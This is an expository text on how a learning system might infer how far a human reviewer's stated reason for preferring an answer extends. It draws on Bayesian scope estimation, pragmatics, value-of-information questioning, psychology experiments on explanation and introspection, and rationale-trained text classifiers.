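"Because it says what it is unsure of" would be one line of a proof that answer A is better. To complete the proof, a learner would have to supply:

- what makes one answer better than another
- a rule that connects admitting doubt with being better in that way
- any facts about the case that the rule needs, such as the weakness of the evidence
- a decision about which of these facts to keep in the learned rule and which to replace with something more general

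People leave most of this out, as the man with the umbrella did, because their listeners usually know it already.

Winston's ANALOGY had to work from similar fragments. It had descriptions of familiar objects with notes about causes, such as a note that a brick is stable because of its flat bottom, but no general rules. To conclude that a cup with a flat bottom is stable, the program behaved as if everything with a flat bottom were stable. Mitchell and colleagues object that the program had no valid basis for this step, since a note about one brick does not establish a rule about all objects. A learner that applied the reviewer's comment to every question would be generalizing in the same way.

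DeJong and Mooney suggest a more modest use for a fragment, as a hint about where to look for the full explanation. They imagine a system that has knowledge of physics and must find a way to turn electricity into light. Without help, its search would be as hard as the one that led Edison to the light bulb. The hint "try tungsten" makes the search much easier, but it also makes the system less likely to discover the neon light. Similarly, the reviewer's comment would direct a learner toward explanations that involve doubt and away from those that involve length, even if length was the real reason for her judgment.

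Even a good hint can lead to several complete proofs. Given suitable facts about the case, a learner could use any premise in the table to prove that answer A has something in its favor.

| Premise the learner adds | Scope of the reason |
|---|---|
| Admitting doubt improves any answer | all questions |
| Admitting doubt improves an answer when the evidence is weak | questions with weak evidence |
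| Admitting doubt improves an answer about a drug dose, because a wrong dose can cause harm | questions about drug doses |

A learner that adds no general premise can apply the comment only to the original pair. The proof therefore makes the choice among the four scopes explicit, but the learner still has to choose.

Proof also fits less well when other considerations can outweigh a reason. A stack is either safe or not, but the reviewer's reason only counts in favor of an answer. The learner can prove that answer A has a merit, but to prove that A is the better answer, it needs a way to weigh merits. Zito-Wolf thinks that treating explanations as proofs excludes much of what people rely on, including rules of thumb and what they have learned from experience about categories of things. Later researchers trained text classifiers on people's reasons without requiring a proof.

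A language model could propose the missing premises, which would save people from writing a domain theory by hand. But a plausible premise can be false, and a valid proof from a false premise can give the wrong scope. The learner would have to test its premises against other judgments. For example, if the reviewer sees no merit in "56, though I am not certain", then admitting doubt does not improve every answer. That would rule out the widest scope, but the learner would still have to choose between the two narrower scopes, drug doses and weak evidence.

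## Estimating a reason's scope by probability and the cost of error

A learner that cannot settle on one scope can give each candidate a probability and revise the probabilities as evidence comes in. The standard method is *Bayes' rule*. The learner starts with a *prior*, its probability for each scope before seeing the evidence. It multiplies each prior by a *likelihood*, which is the probability of getting that evidence if the scope is the right one. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1, which gives the *posterior* probabilities:

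posterior = (prior × likelihood) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all the scopes)

Suppose users ask 100 types of question equally often. The evidence is weak on 40 of them, and 10 of those 40 concern drug doses. "Drug doses" here means only doses on which the evidence is weak, like the child's, so that each scope lies inside the next and the arithmetic stays simple. A reviewer who writes down a reason probably means it to apply beyond one pair of answers, so we can set aside "this pair only" for now. Let the priors be 0.2 for drug doses, 0.5 for weak evidence and 0.3 for all questions. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

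### The size principle

Suppose first that the reviewer chose the question about the child's dose herself, at random from the questions her reason covers. The chance of her choosing this type of question was 1 in 10 if she had only drug doses in mind, and 1 in 100 if she had all questions in mind.

| Scope | Types of question | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
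| Drug doses | 10 | 0.2 | 1/10 | 0.0200 | 56.3% |
| Weak evidence | 40 | 0.5 | 1/40 | 0.0125 | 35.2% |
| All questions | 100 | 0.3 | 1/100 | 0.0030 | 8.5% |

Before the example, weak evidence was the more probable scope. The example made drug doses more probable, because any given example is more likely under a small scope that contains it than under a large one. Psychologists call this the *size principle*.

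If the reviewer then gives the same reason for a judgment about the Bronze Age town, the likelihood for "drug doses" falls to zero, the probability of "weak evidence" rises to 91.2%, and "all questions" ends at 8.8%. If her second example is another poorly studied dose instead, the probability of "drug doses" rises to 85.4%. A learner therefore finds out more about how far a reason extends from varied examples than from similar ones.

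### Who chose the example

In practice, somebody else probably put the question in the reviewer's queue. If she would have received it regardless of what her reason covered, its arrival isn't evidence about the size of the scope. All three scopes contain the question, so they have the same likelihood, and the posteriors equal the priors. A second example about the Bronze Age town would still rule out the drug-dose scope, but the probability of the weak-evidence scope would rise only to 62.5%.

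Whether the size principle applies depends on how the example reached the learner. Suppose the reviewer works through a random queue and cites doubt wherever that reason applies, and her employer then gives the learner one of the comments citing doubt, chosen at random. The size principle applies again because, although the reviewer chose none of the questions, the employer has in effect drawn one from inside the scope of her reason.

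People give some weight to who chose an example, though less than early results suggested. In 2007, Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum showed participants three similar objects that shared a made-up name. Either a teacher who knew the name's meaning had picked the objects, or the participants had found two of them by guessing. Participants were more likely to restrict the name to that narrow kind of object when the teacher had picked. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the experiment five times. All five results were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. The effect size pooled across these and the original results was 0.53, about a third of what Xu and Tenenbaum had found.

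The evidence that people follow the size principle is mixed. According to the principle, hearing a new word used for three Dalmatians should favor the meaning "Dalmatian" over "dog" more strongly than hearing it used for one. *When More Evidence Makes Word Learning Less Suspicious* (2011) reproduced this effect in children, but children who knew more about the categories showed it less, and it disappeared when the experimenters kept emphasizing the new word.

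Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, studied a game in which people see a few numbers and judge which others belong to the same concept. Given 2 and 8, the size principle favors the narrower concept, "powers of two", over "even numbers". On a scale from 0 to 1, a Bayesian model's average divergence from people's answers was 0.36 at its standard setting and 0.30 after tuning. A version without the size principle scored 0.33, so the principle explained little of what people did in this game. A version that ignored priors and used only the concept with the highest likelihood did much worse, at 0.66.

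### What the wording adds

The reviewer's choice of words is evidence too. *Rational-speech-act* models describe a listener who asks why a speaker used one wording when others were available. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, works through the sentence "Alex ate some of the cookies", where there were four cookies:

1. A literal listener excludes only what the words exclude. "Some" leaves one, two, three or four cookies, each with a probability of 25%. "All" leaves only four.
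2. A speaker favors words that would lead the literal listener to the right number. If Alex ate all four, "all" is four times as likely to succeed as "some", so the speaker says "all" 80% of the time.
3. A pragmatic listener reasons backward from the speaker's habits. On hearing "some", this listener gives only about a 6% chance that Alex ate all four.

A reviewer who had only drug doses in mind could have written "because an answer about a dose should say what it is unsure of". That wording fits only drug doses, while "because it says what it is unsure of" also fits the two wider scopes, weak evidence and all questions. A literal listener who starts with equal odds would identify drug doses every time from the narrow wording and a third of the time from the broad one. If the reviewer has only these two wordings and chooses each in proportion to how often it would identify her scope, she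 will use the broad one a quarter of the time when she means drug doses and always when she means either wider scope. After the single example she chose herself, her broad wording lowers the probability that she meant drug doses from 56% to 24%, and raises the probability of weak evidence to 61% and of all questions to 15%.

This inference is weaker if she was just being brief. Degen's model gives each wording a penalty, so a speaker may prefer a short phrase to a more precise one. If a reviewer who means drug doses would leave out the dose half the time to save typing, the probability of that scope falls only to 39%.

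The reviewer may also have had no reason to mention the background. *Inferring word meanings by assuming that speakers are informative* (Frank and Goodman, 2014) assumes that speakers choose words that apply to what they are describing and to little else. In one example, two dinosaurs wear bandannas but only one wears a headband, and a speaker describes that one as "a dinosaur with a dax". The paper's model gives a two-thirds chance that "dax" means the headband. A reviewer comparing two answers would likewise mention what sets them apart, and could leave out an enabler that both share, such as the weak evidence.

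She might have written a general statement instead, such as "good answers say what they are unsure of". Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, point out that no fixed percentage of cases makes such sentences true. "Robins lay eggs" sounds right and "robins are female" sounds odd, although about half of robins fit each description. "Mosquitos carry malaria" sounds right although very few mosquitos do.

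In their model, a generalization is true if the share of cases that fit it exceeds some threshold, but the listener doesn't know the threshold and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. A share of 40% then has a 40% chance of being enough, so the listener multiplies the prior probability of each possible share by the share itself. Hearing that robins lay eggs is informative because many kinds of animal don't, whereas hearing that robins are female tells the listener little because nearly every kind of animal is about half female. The model accounted for 99.8% of the variation in how often people agreed with 30 such sentences about animals. People's estimates of the share of animals with each feature accounted for only 51% on their own.

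The three scopes cover 10%, 40% and 100% of question types. Multiplying by these shares exactly cancels the likelihoods of 1/10, 1/40 and 1/100 from the reviewer's example, so the probabilities return to 20%, 50% and 30%. On this model, one general sentence undoes the narrowing effect of one chosen example, but it does not show that she meant all questions. (Tessler and Goodman tested agreement with familiar facts, which is some distance from interpreting a reviewer's reasons.)

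Another approach is to estimate the speaker's *horizon*, meaning how many future choices she has in mind. In the model in *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), speakers who are thinking only of the present choice tend to give instructions, such as "pick answer A", while those with a longer horizon tend to describe what is valuable, such as admitting doubt. A companion paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), shows that a listener who assumes a longer horizon than the speaker intended overgeneralizes and does worse than one who takes the words literally. Treating the horizon as unknown leads to more cautious conclusions and avoids this risk. A comment box that asks for a reason will get descriptions even from reviewers who are thinking only of the pair in front of them, so the drug-dose comment may have a short horizon even though it looks like a description.

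### How sure the learner has to be

Suppose the learner must now score two answers about the Bronze Age town, one of which admits doubt. The reviewer's reason applies here if its scope is either questions with weak evidence or all questions. If we ignore her wording and use only the one example she chose, the probability that it applies is 35.2% + 8.5%, or about 44%.

Let G be the gain from applying the reason where it belongs, L the loss from applying it where it does not, and p the chance that it belongs. If holding back counts as zero, the learner should apply the reason when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means when:

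p > L / (G + L)

If wrongly applying the reason does twice as much harm as rightly applying it does good, the threshold for applying it is two thirds. A probability of 44% is below that, so the learner should hold back or ask. But the table shows how easily other assumptions about the same comment change the decision.

| Assumption | Chance that the reason covers the town | Apply it? |
|---|---|---|
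| She chose the example, and her wording is ignored | 44% | no |
| She chose it, and would have mentioned the dose half the time if she meant only doses | 61% | no |
| She chose it, and would have mentioned the dose three quarters of the time if she meant only doses | 76% | yes |
| She did not choose it, and her wording is ignored | 80% | yes |

The threshold also changes with the stakes. The blurry photograph of a pill bottle is another weak-evidence question that isn't about a dose, so the chance that the reason covers it is also 44%. But a needless admission of doubt takes the user a few seconds to read, while a missing one could lead to the wrong medicine. If applying the reason correctly does four times as much good as applying it wrongly does harm, the threshold falls to one fifth. The learner should then credit the admission of doubt about the pill but not the one about the town, even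 though the reason is equally likely to cover both.

### When to ask

The learner could ask the reviewer whether she would also want doubt admitted on a history question with little evidence. Decision theorists call the expected benefit of such an answer the *value of information*. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966).

If one right application gains 1 and one wrong application loses 2, a learner at 44% that doesn't ask will hold back and gain nothing. If it asks and the reviewer answers accurately, there is a 44% chance that she says yes and the learner gains 1. The expected gain from asking is therefore 0.44, and the learner should ask if the harm from interrupting her is less than that. The reviewer's answer would also settle the other 29 types of weak-evidence question outside drug doses, so asking may be worthwhile even if the harm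 is greater than 0.44.

Asking is still useful when the learner is confident enough to act. At 76%, the learner would apply the reason without asking and expect to gain about 0.27. With an accurate answer it would expect to gain 0.76, so the question is worth about 0.49, slightly more than before, and its value now comes from preventing a serious mistake.

A question is worthless if no answer could change what the learner does, as *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) explains. For example, the learner would gain nothing by asking about another poorly studied drug dose, because all three scopes cover it. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a test of whether AI agents can find the useful questions. The test uses planning problems in which a program can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a reviewer's intentions,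 so the learner must rely on its estimated probabilities.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use this kind of calculation to decide when an AI agent should interrupt its user with a question. They weigh the expected gain from the question against the effort of answering it, and they criticize fixed confidence thresholds, which someone has to tune for each task.

The reviewer may also answer carelessly. When both kinds of error are equally bad, *CAPTURE* (2026) recommends asking when the chance that the best guess is wrong exceeds the chance that the answer is wrong plus the burden of asking, measured as a fraction of the harm from an error. The best guess about the town would be to hold back, with a 44% chance of error. If the reviewer answers wrongly 10% of the time, asking is worthwhile as long as its burden is less than 34% of the harm from an error.

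In *CAPTURE*, the user's confirmation partly defines the right answer. A reviewer with only a vague idea of how far her reason applies may decide its scope when she answers rather than recall what she meant. The learner can still follow her answer in later cases, but should not treat it as proof of what she meant when she wrote the comment.

### Scopes missing from the list

Bayes' rule divides probability only among the scopes that somebody has listed. Suppose the learner puts "this pair only" back on the list with a prior of 5% and reduces the other priors in proportion. This scope contains one type of question, so its likelihood is 1. After one example that the reviewer chose, its probability rises to 60%, and the chance that her reason covers the Bronze Age town falls from 44% to 18%.

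A learner that ignored priors would always choose "this pair only". Bazigaran and Sohn found similar behavior in o1-mini, an older OpenAI model, which seldom generalized beyond a single number. Of the Bayesian model versions they tried, the one without priors matched o1-mini's answers best.

Priors also help a learner reject contrived scopes. "Weak evidence, except for Bronze Age towns" covers 39 types of question instead of the 40 covered by plain "weak evidence", so it makes the child's dose a slightly more likely example. Only a low prior prevents the learner from taking the contrived scope seriously. Even a scope's size depends on how someone chose to divide questions into types. Dividing drug doses more finely would enlarge any scope that includes them.

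A learner could base its priors on how widely the same reviewers' earlier reasons turned out to apply, or on experiments that measure how people usually interpret reasons. An explanation-based learner could also use its domain theory to rule out some scopes. None of these sources guarantees that the right scope is among the candidates.

Suppose the reviewer really meant "questions where a mistake could hurt someone". She next sees two answers about the standard adult dose of a common painkiller and prefers the one whose writer admits not knowing whether the user has liver disease, giving the same reason as before. The evidence on this dose is strong, so the question falls outside both narrower scopes, and the probability of "all questions" rises to 100%. The learner will now reward "56, though I am not certain". Further examples about dangerous mistakes will not correct it, because "all questions"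 covers them all.

The learner could reserve some probability for "none of these", but it would then have to guess how likely each example is under a scope that nobody has described. A more practical option is to check the surviving scope by asking the reviewer about a case where it seems implausible, such as 7 times 8. If the reviewer sees no merit in the hedge there, every scope on the list has a probability of zero, and the learner needs a new list.

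## Experiments on how people give reasons and learn from explanations

A learner who asks the reviewer about 7 times 8 is relying on her to know why she preferred answer A. Psychologists have tested whether people know the reasons for their choices by changing something that affects those choices and then asking people to explain them.

### Causes that people do not mention

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their best-known study, 52 passersby compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when an interviewer asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

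In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later named examples from various categories. Those who had learned "ocean-moon", for instance, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students almost never cited the word pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

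People also cited causes that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who had read it said it increased the impact. Students who had not read the passage predicted much the same effect.

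Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgments using general beliefs about what tends to influence people. Such explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. The drug-dose reviewer might therefore cite the admission of doubt because it seems like something that should matter in a medical answer, and she could easily be correct. The studies do not show how often people are wrong about their reasons in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected mistakes. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

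The stocking study has a more serious problem. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), suggest that shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and switched to each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. Because the stockings were identical, this rule would lead them to the rightmost pair. A shopper who said she had compared quality would then be telling the truth, and position would matter only because it set the order of comparison. Similarly, in an example from Newell and Shanks, if someone views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, it would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced her.

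*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking study, raises the related objection that researchers have confused knowing how one made a decision with knowing what caused the decision process to go as it did. Newell and Shanks also cite later research in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could, which suggests they were not just relying on common beliefs. But Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences.

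Even if the critics are right and the shopper was comparing quality, her reason could mislead a learner. The pair she chose was no better than the others, so a learner who took her choice as an example of good quality would learn nothing true about stockings.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect some invented reasons in individual cases. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the person the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

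Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including switches that people reported noticing only in a later interview raised the share to no more than 26%. In most of the remaining cases, people explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blond woman. Others described the face they had chosen, for example by mentioning a smile while looking at a solemn face. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice the switch *choice blindness*.

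Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jams and teas. Participants noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Some may have noticed a switch but been too polite to accuse the experimenter of a mistake, though Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the face experiment had ruled this out. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, report that later studies still found the effect after accounting for attention, engagement and social pressure.

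Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between the reasons people gave for switched faces and the reasons they gave for real choices. A learner therefore cannot tell from a comment's confidence and detail whether it describes why the reviewer chose as she did. But the experiment does not show that people usually invent their reasons. Many people have no settled criteria for attractive faces, whereas a reviewer of medical answers may have thought about what makes such answers good, and can reread both answers while she writes. A developer could test reviewers by occasionally swapping the labels on two answers before the comment box opens.

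### When giving a reason changes the judgment

Asking for a reason can also affect the judgment itself. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained experts had already ranked. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university major. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' rankings was 0.55 for those who had written about their majors, but only 0.11 for those who had written about the jams.

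In Wilson and Schooler's second study, 243 students chose college courses. Students who analyzed their reasons and students who evaluated every attribute of every course both made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler think that giving reasons draws attention to features that are easy to put into words, such as the chunkiness of a jam, and that people then give those features too much weight.

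The jam result may depend on when people wrote their reasons. Most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have relied on whatever they could remember and describe. Five people in an early version wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts', but five people are too few to establish much. It is also debatable whether students who disagree with experts about jam have made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude after giving reasons need not be harmful and might even leave people better informed. They still think the change can have bad consequences, because people often form satisfactory preferences without being asked for reasons.

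The reasons that students gave for liking or disliking a jam closely matched their later ratings. The students may have wanted to look consistent, but the match suggests a trade-off in when to ask reviewers for reasons. If reviewers write the reason before they choose, it may be accurate because it helped to produce the choice, but the choice may be worse. Asking for the reason afterward cannot affect that choice, but reviewers may make the reason up. A developer could have some reviewers explain first, some explain afterward and some give no reason, and then compare the quality of their choices.

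### Reasons that people endorse anyway

Suppose a developer tests the drug-dose reviewer and finds that she chooses the shorter answer whether or not it admits doubt. She preferred answer A because it was shorter. The results surprise the reviewer, but she still believes that an answer should admit doubt when the evidence is weak.

A learner should use brevity to predict her next choice, but should usually follow the reason she endorses when trying to meet her standards. Similarly, a shopper who discovered that she tends to choose the rightmost stockings would still want an assistant to buy good stockings rather than whichever pair was on the right.

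But the learner can no longer treat the original choice as evidence of how much an admission of doubt matters to her. On the reason model of precedent, her choice and comment together showed that the admission outweighs extra length. If she would have chosen answer A without the admission, she did not accept the extra length for its sake. The drug-dose pair also becomes a poor guide to how widely her reason applies. The reason may come from a general belief about good answers, and the learner needs to find out how far that belief extends.

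Asking whether she stands by her comment is a weak test, since people in the face experiment readily defended choices they had not made. A better test would be to show her new pairs, some about drugs and some about the Bronze Age town, in which the long answer admits doubt and the short one does not. If she keeps choosing the short answers, her behavior conflicts with her stated standard, and someone must decide which to follow. For medical questions the standard seems the better choice, because her preference for short answers does not make a dose safer.

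### How explaining leads people to broad patterns

People who receive a judgment may also try to explain it for themselves. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, proposed that explaining pushes people toward broad generalizations. On their *subsumptive constraints* account, an explanation shows how something fits a general pattern. For example, we explain Bob's cold by saying that he caught a germ from someone, a pattern that also covers many other illnesses. People trying to explain something will therefore look for patterns that cover as many cases as possible.

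Williams and Lombrozo tested this with pictures of eight alien robots, four called glorps and four called drents. Most glorps had square bodies and most drents had round ones, so body shape was an obvious clue, but it worked for only six of the eight. The feet were a less obvious clue that worked for all eight, since every glorp had pointy feet and every drent had flat feet, although no two robots had feet of the same shape.

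In the first experiment, 150 people either explained why each robot might belong to its category or described the robot. In the second, 240 people explained or thought aloud about just two robots, which either fit the body-shape rule or were exceptions to it. All participants could see the full set while they studied. The table shows how many later reported each rule.

| Task | People | Foot rule (fits all 8) | Body rule (fits 6 of 8) |
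|---|---|---|---|
| Explain all eight robots | 75 | 26 | 14 |
| Describe all eight robots | 75 | 6 | 40 |
| Explain two that fit the body rule | 60 | 22 | 19 |
| Explain the two exceptions | 60 | 26 | 10 |
| Think aloud about two that fit the body rule | 60 | 8 | 17 |
| Think aloud about the two exceptions | 60 | 8 | 22 |

Explaining helped people find the foot rule in both experiments, but not because explainers paid more attention to feet. People who described the robots mentioned feet more often, but they tended to name particular shapes, such as triangles, without noticing what the shapes had in common. They remembered the details of typical robots better than the explainers did.

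Background knowledge affects which patterns explainers find. In *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning* (2013), Williams and Lombrozo gave some participants robots with meaningful labels such as "indoor" and "outdoor", which made it easy to see why the shape of a robot's feet might matter. Participants who had these labels and also explained were the most likely to find a pattern that fit their prior knowledge. The effect was weaker when they believed this knowledge was irrelevant to the categories. Williams and Lombrozo suggest that explainers use what they already know to judge how widely a pattern will hold, much as an explanation-based learner uses its domain theory. A learner who knows why doubt matters in medicine may therefore be better able to see that it also matters in archaeology.

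### Patterns with exceptions

In the robot experiments, the broadest pattern was also the correct one. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) studied what happens when a tempting pattern has exceptions.

In their first experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten vehicles into two categories, Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had its own color, one feature related to climate and three irrelevant features. A Dax might drive on glaciers, for instance, and a Kez might drive in jungles. The experiment went as follows:

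1. A participant read a description of a vehicle and had up to ten seconds to classify it.
2. The computer gave the correct category.
3. The participant had seven seconds to study the vehicle. Half of the participants explained aloud why it might belong to its category, and the other half said whatever they were thinking.
4. After all ten vehicles, the round started again. It repeated until the participant classified all ten correctly or had completed 15 rounds.

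For some participants, the climate pattern had no exceptions. For the others, the researchers swapped the climate features of two vehicles in each round, so two of the ten broke the pattern. Color was always reliable, so anyone could get a perfect score by memorizing which colors were Dax and which were Kez.

When there were exceptions, 52% of the explainers never reached a perfect score, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. Without exceptions, the explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

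When tested on what they had learned, the explainers were better at classifying a vehicle from its climate feature alone and worse at classifying it from its color alone, whether or not the pattern had exceptions. If a vehicle had the color of one category and the climate feature of the other, explainers were more likely to classify it by climate. Extra effort alone doesn't explain these results, because it should have helped them learn the colors too.

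In the second experiment, 164 participants learned which of ten fictional people often gave to charity and which rarely did. Age and personality each predicted how often someone gave, either perfectly or with two exceptions, while names and photographs identified each person. Participants went through the list five times. One group explained each person's behavior while studying, and the other expected to explain it later.

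Explaining made no significant difference when the patterns were perfect, but it increased errors when the patterns had exceptions. Explainers did significantly worse on the exceptions by the second round, and they were still doing worse in the fifth, after seeing the correct answers repeatedly. They made somewhat more errors on people who fit the patterns too, though not significantly more. Williams and colleagues suspect that explainers who met an exception switched between age and personality instead of giving up on patterns.

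These results look like overgeneralization, but a computer error destroyed nearly all the recordings of what participants said, so we don't know whether those who did worst had stated the broadest rules. How much the errors matter also depends on the task. Someone who always followed the climate pattern would get eight vehicles out of ten right, and Williams and colleagues point out that ignoring exceptions can help when observations are noisy. If a reviewer sometimes clicks the wrong answer by accident, a learner should ignore some of her odd choices. But if her odd choices all concern one rarely used drug, ignoring them could be dangerous.

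Williams and colleagues also warn that explaining a single unrepresentative observation could encourage stereotypes. Schauer has a similar worry about judges who write rules with one vivid case in mind.

### When counterevidence corrects the mistake

Exceptions had a different effect in the robot experiment, where people could replace a flawed pattern with a better one. Of the 60 people who explained the two robots that broke the body rule, 26 reported the foot rule and only ten reported the body rule. The people learning about vehicles had only ten separate colors to use instead, and explaining seems to make people neglect that kind of detail.

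*Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning* (Brockbank and Walker, 2022) summarizes studies in which explaining made people less attentive to evidence against a broad generalization. It also cites studies in which explaining helped people revise their beliefs once the contrary evidence was strong enough.

Brockbank and Walker's own research suggests a way to help learners who have settled on the wrong rule. In their first experiment, 86 students saw eight fishing lures, some of which had caught fish, and either explained or described each result. Lures with a pointed shape at the bottom caught fish. The students then stated the best rule they had found and rated six rules supplied by the researchers, with the evidence back on the screen. Across two experiments, explaining helped people come up with broad, abstract rules but did not affect how they rated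 rules they were given.

If this holds more widely, a learner who applies the reviewer's comment too broadly may not have thought of a narrower scope. Showing the learner several of the reviewer's judgments alongside possible scopes, such as "drug doses", "weak evidence" and "all questions", could then work better than asking the learner to think harder about one judgment.

People can also explain the exceptions to a pattern. Kon and Lombrozo, in *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, invented creatures that ate either flies or crabs. The fly-eaters lived on land and the crab-eaters lived in water, with two exceptions. For some participants, the exceptions had nothing in common. For others, both were newborns, so the rule "land creatures eat flies and water creatures eat crabs, except newborns" predicted every creature's diet. The direction of a creature's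 snout also predicted its diet, with no exceptions.

Overall, people who explained were more likely to find the snout rule. They apparently kept looking for a single pattern even when a rule with a known exception would have predicted everything, but the evidence for this is weak. In the first experiment, the effect of explaining was not significant among just the people who saw the newborns.

The difference was clearer in people's ratings on a seven-point scale. They rated the snout rule 2.39 points above the plain habitat rule when the exceptions were arbitrary, but only 1.22 points above when the exceptions were newborns. People seem to mark a rule down less for exceptions that make sense. A reviewer may therefore find it easier to get her reason accepted if she adds "except where the answer is certain, because a warning there is just noise" than if she lists arithmetic and spelling as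 exceptions without saying why.

### Exceptions to a general statement

In most of these experiments, people had to find a pattern themselves. Simmons and Gelman (2025), in *The role of exceptions in children's and adults' judgments about generic statements*, instead studied how people treat a generalization stated by someone else. They told 560 adults and 141 children aged 5 to 11, for example, that "Wugs have blue horns" and showed them six of these imaginary animals. Some had blue horns, and the others had either horns of another color or no horns.

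Both adults and children were less willing to accept the statement when the exceptions had red horns than when they had no horns. How eye-catching the alternative was made no difference. A further study, in which 120 adults and 97 children chose between two sets of animals, gave the same result. People therefore seem to consider what the exceptions are like as well as how many there are. A model of general statements based only on the share of matching cases would not account for this.

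The reviewer's statement that "good answers say what they are unsure of" is like "Wugs have blue horns". A plain "56" lacks an admission of doubt, much as a wug might lack horns, while "56, and I am completely certain" is more like a wug with red horns. If she approved of both replies, her approval of the second might do more to make a listener doubt her general statement, even though approving either one wouldn't show that she had changed her mind about questions with weak evidence. This is only an analogy, since Simmons and Gelman asked whether statements about animals were true, not how far a reason for a judgment applied.

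### Making up an explanation and being given one

The people in the robot, vehicle and charity experiments received correct answers without reasons and came up with their own explanations, like a new employee who sees which answers the reviewer preferred but not her comments. Williams and colleagues predict that prompts to explain may have little effect on people who have already received good instruction, and a speaker's reason could serve as that instruction. But a broadly worded reason, such as "because it says what it is unsure of", could also make overgeneralization worse.

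The tasks were artificial too. The researchers decided in advance which category each robot or vehicle belonged to, and mistakes had little consequence for the participants. A reviewer, however, may have no settled view about the Bronze Age town, in which case there is no correct answer yet for the learner to infer.

In an experiment closer to the reviewer's case, speakers would judge pairs of answers, give their reasons, and privately mark which other questions each reason covers. Other participants would see the judgments, with or without the reasons, and predict what the speaker had marked. Some would have to explain each judgment before predicting. The researchers could then count how often people extended a reason too far or not far enough, and see whether explaining made either mistake more common.

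## Text classifiers trained on annotators' reasons

Researchers who train text classifiers on people's reasons rarely ask the annotators how far they meant each reason to extend, so the training method has to determine this. Annotators record each reason as a *rationale*, either by marking the words in a text that justify its label or by writing a sentence that explains the label. The drug-dose reviewer could mark the words in answer A that describe the figure as uncertain, or she could write "because it says what it is unsure of". Her sentence could describe thousands of answers, even if the words she marked never appear in another one.

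### Marked words and contrast examples

*Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) tested whether marked phrases could help a classifier tell favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones. In each of 1,800 reviews, one annotator marked the phrases that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, usually seven or eight.

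For each marked phrase, the researchers made a *contrast example*, a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. The copy contains less evidence for the label, so the classifier should score it less strongly than the original.

Their classifier gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. Training normally looks for weights that give each favorable review a score of at least 1 and each unfavorable one a score of −1 or lower. Zaidan and colleagues added another constraint:

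y × (score of the review − score of the contrast example) ≥ μ

Here y is 1 for a favorable review and −1 for an unfavorable one, and μ is the smallest acceptable gap. Training allows the classifier to miss either target with a penalty, so one odd mark does not determine the weights.

Suppose a favorable review contains the words "enchanting", "romance", "dull" and "ending", the annotator marked "enchanting", and μ is 0.5. The table compares two sets of invented weights. (It leaves out a step that adjusts for the length of the review.)

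| | Without the marks | With the marks |
|---|---|---|
| enchanting | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| romance | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| dull | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| ending | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Score of the review | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Score without "enchanting" | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Both sets of weights label the review correctly, but only the second has a large enough gap. The first relies mainly on "romance", which may just happen to be common in the favorable reviews used for training.

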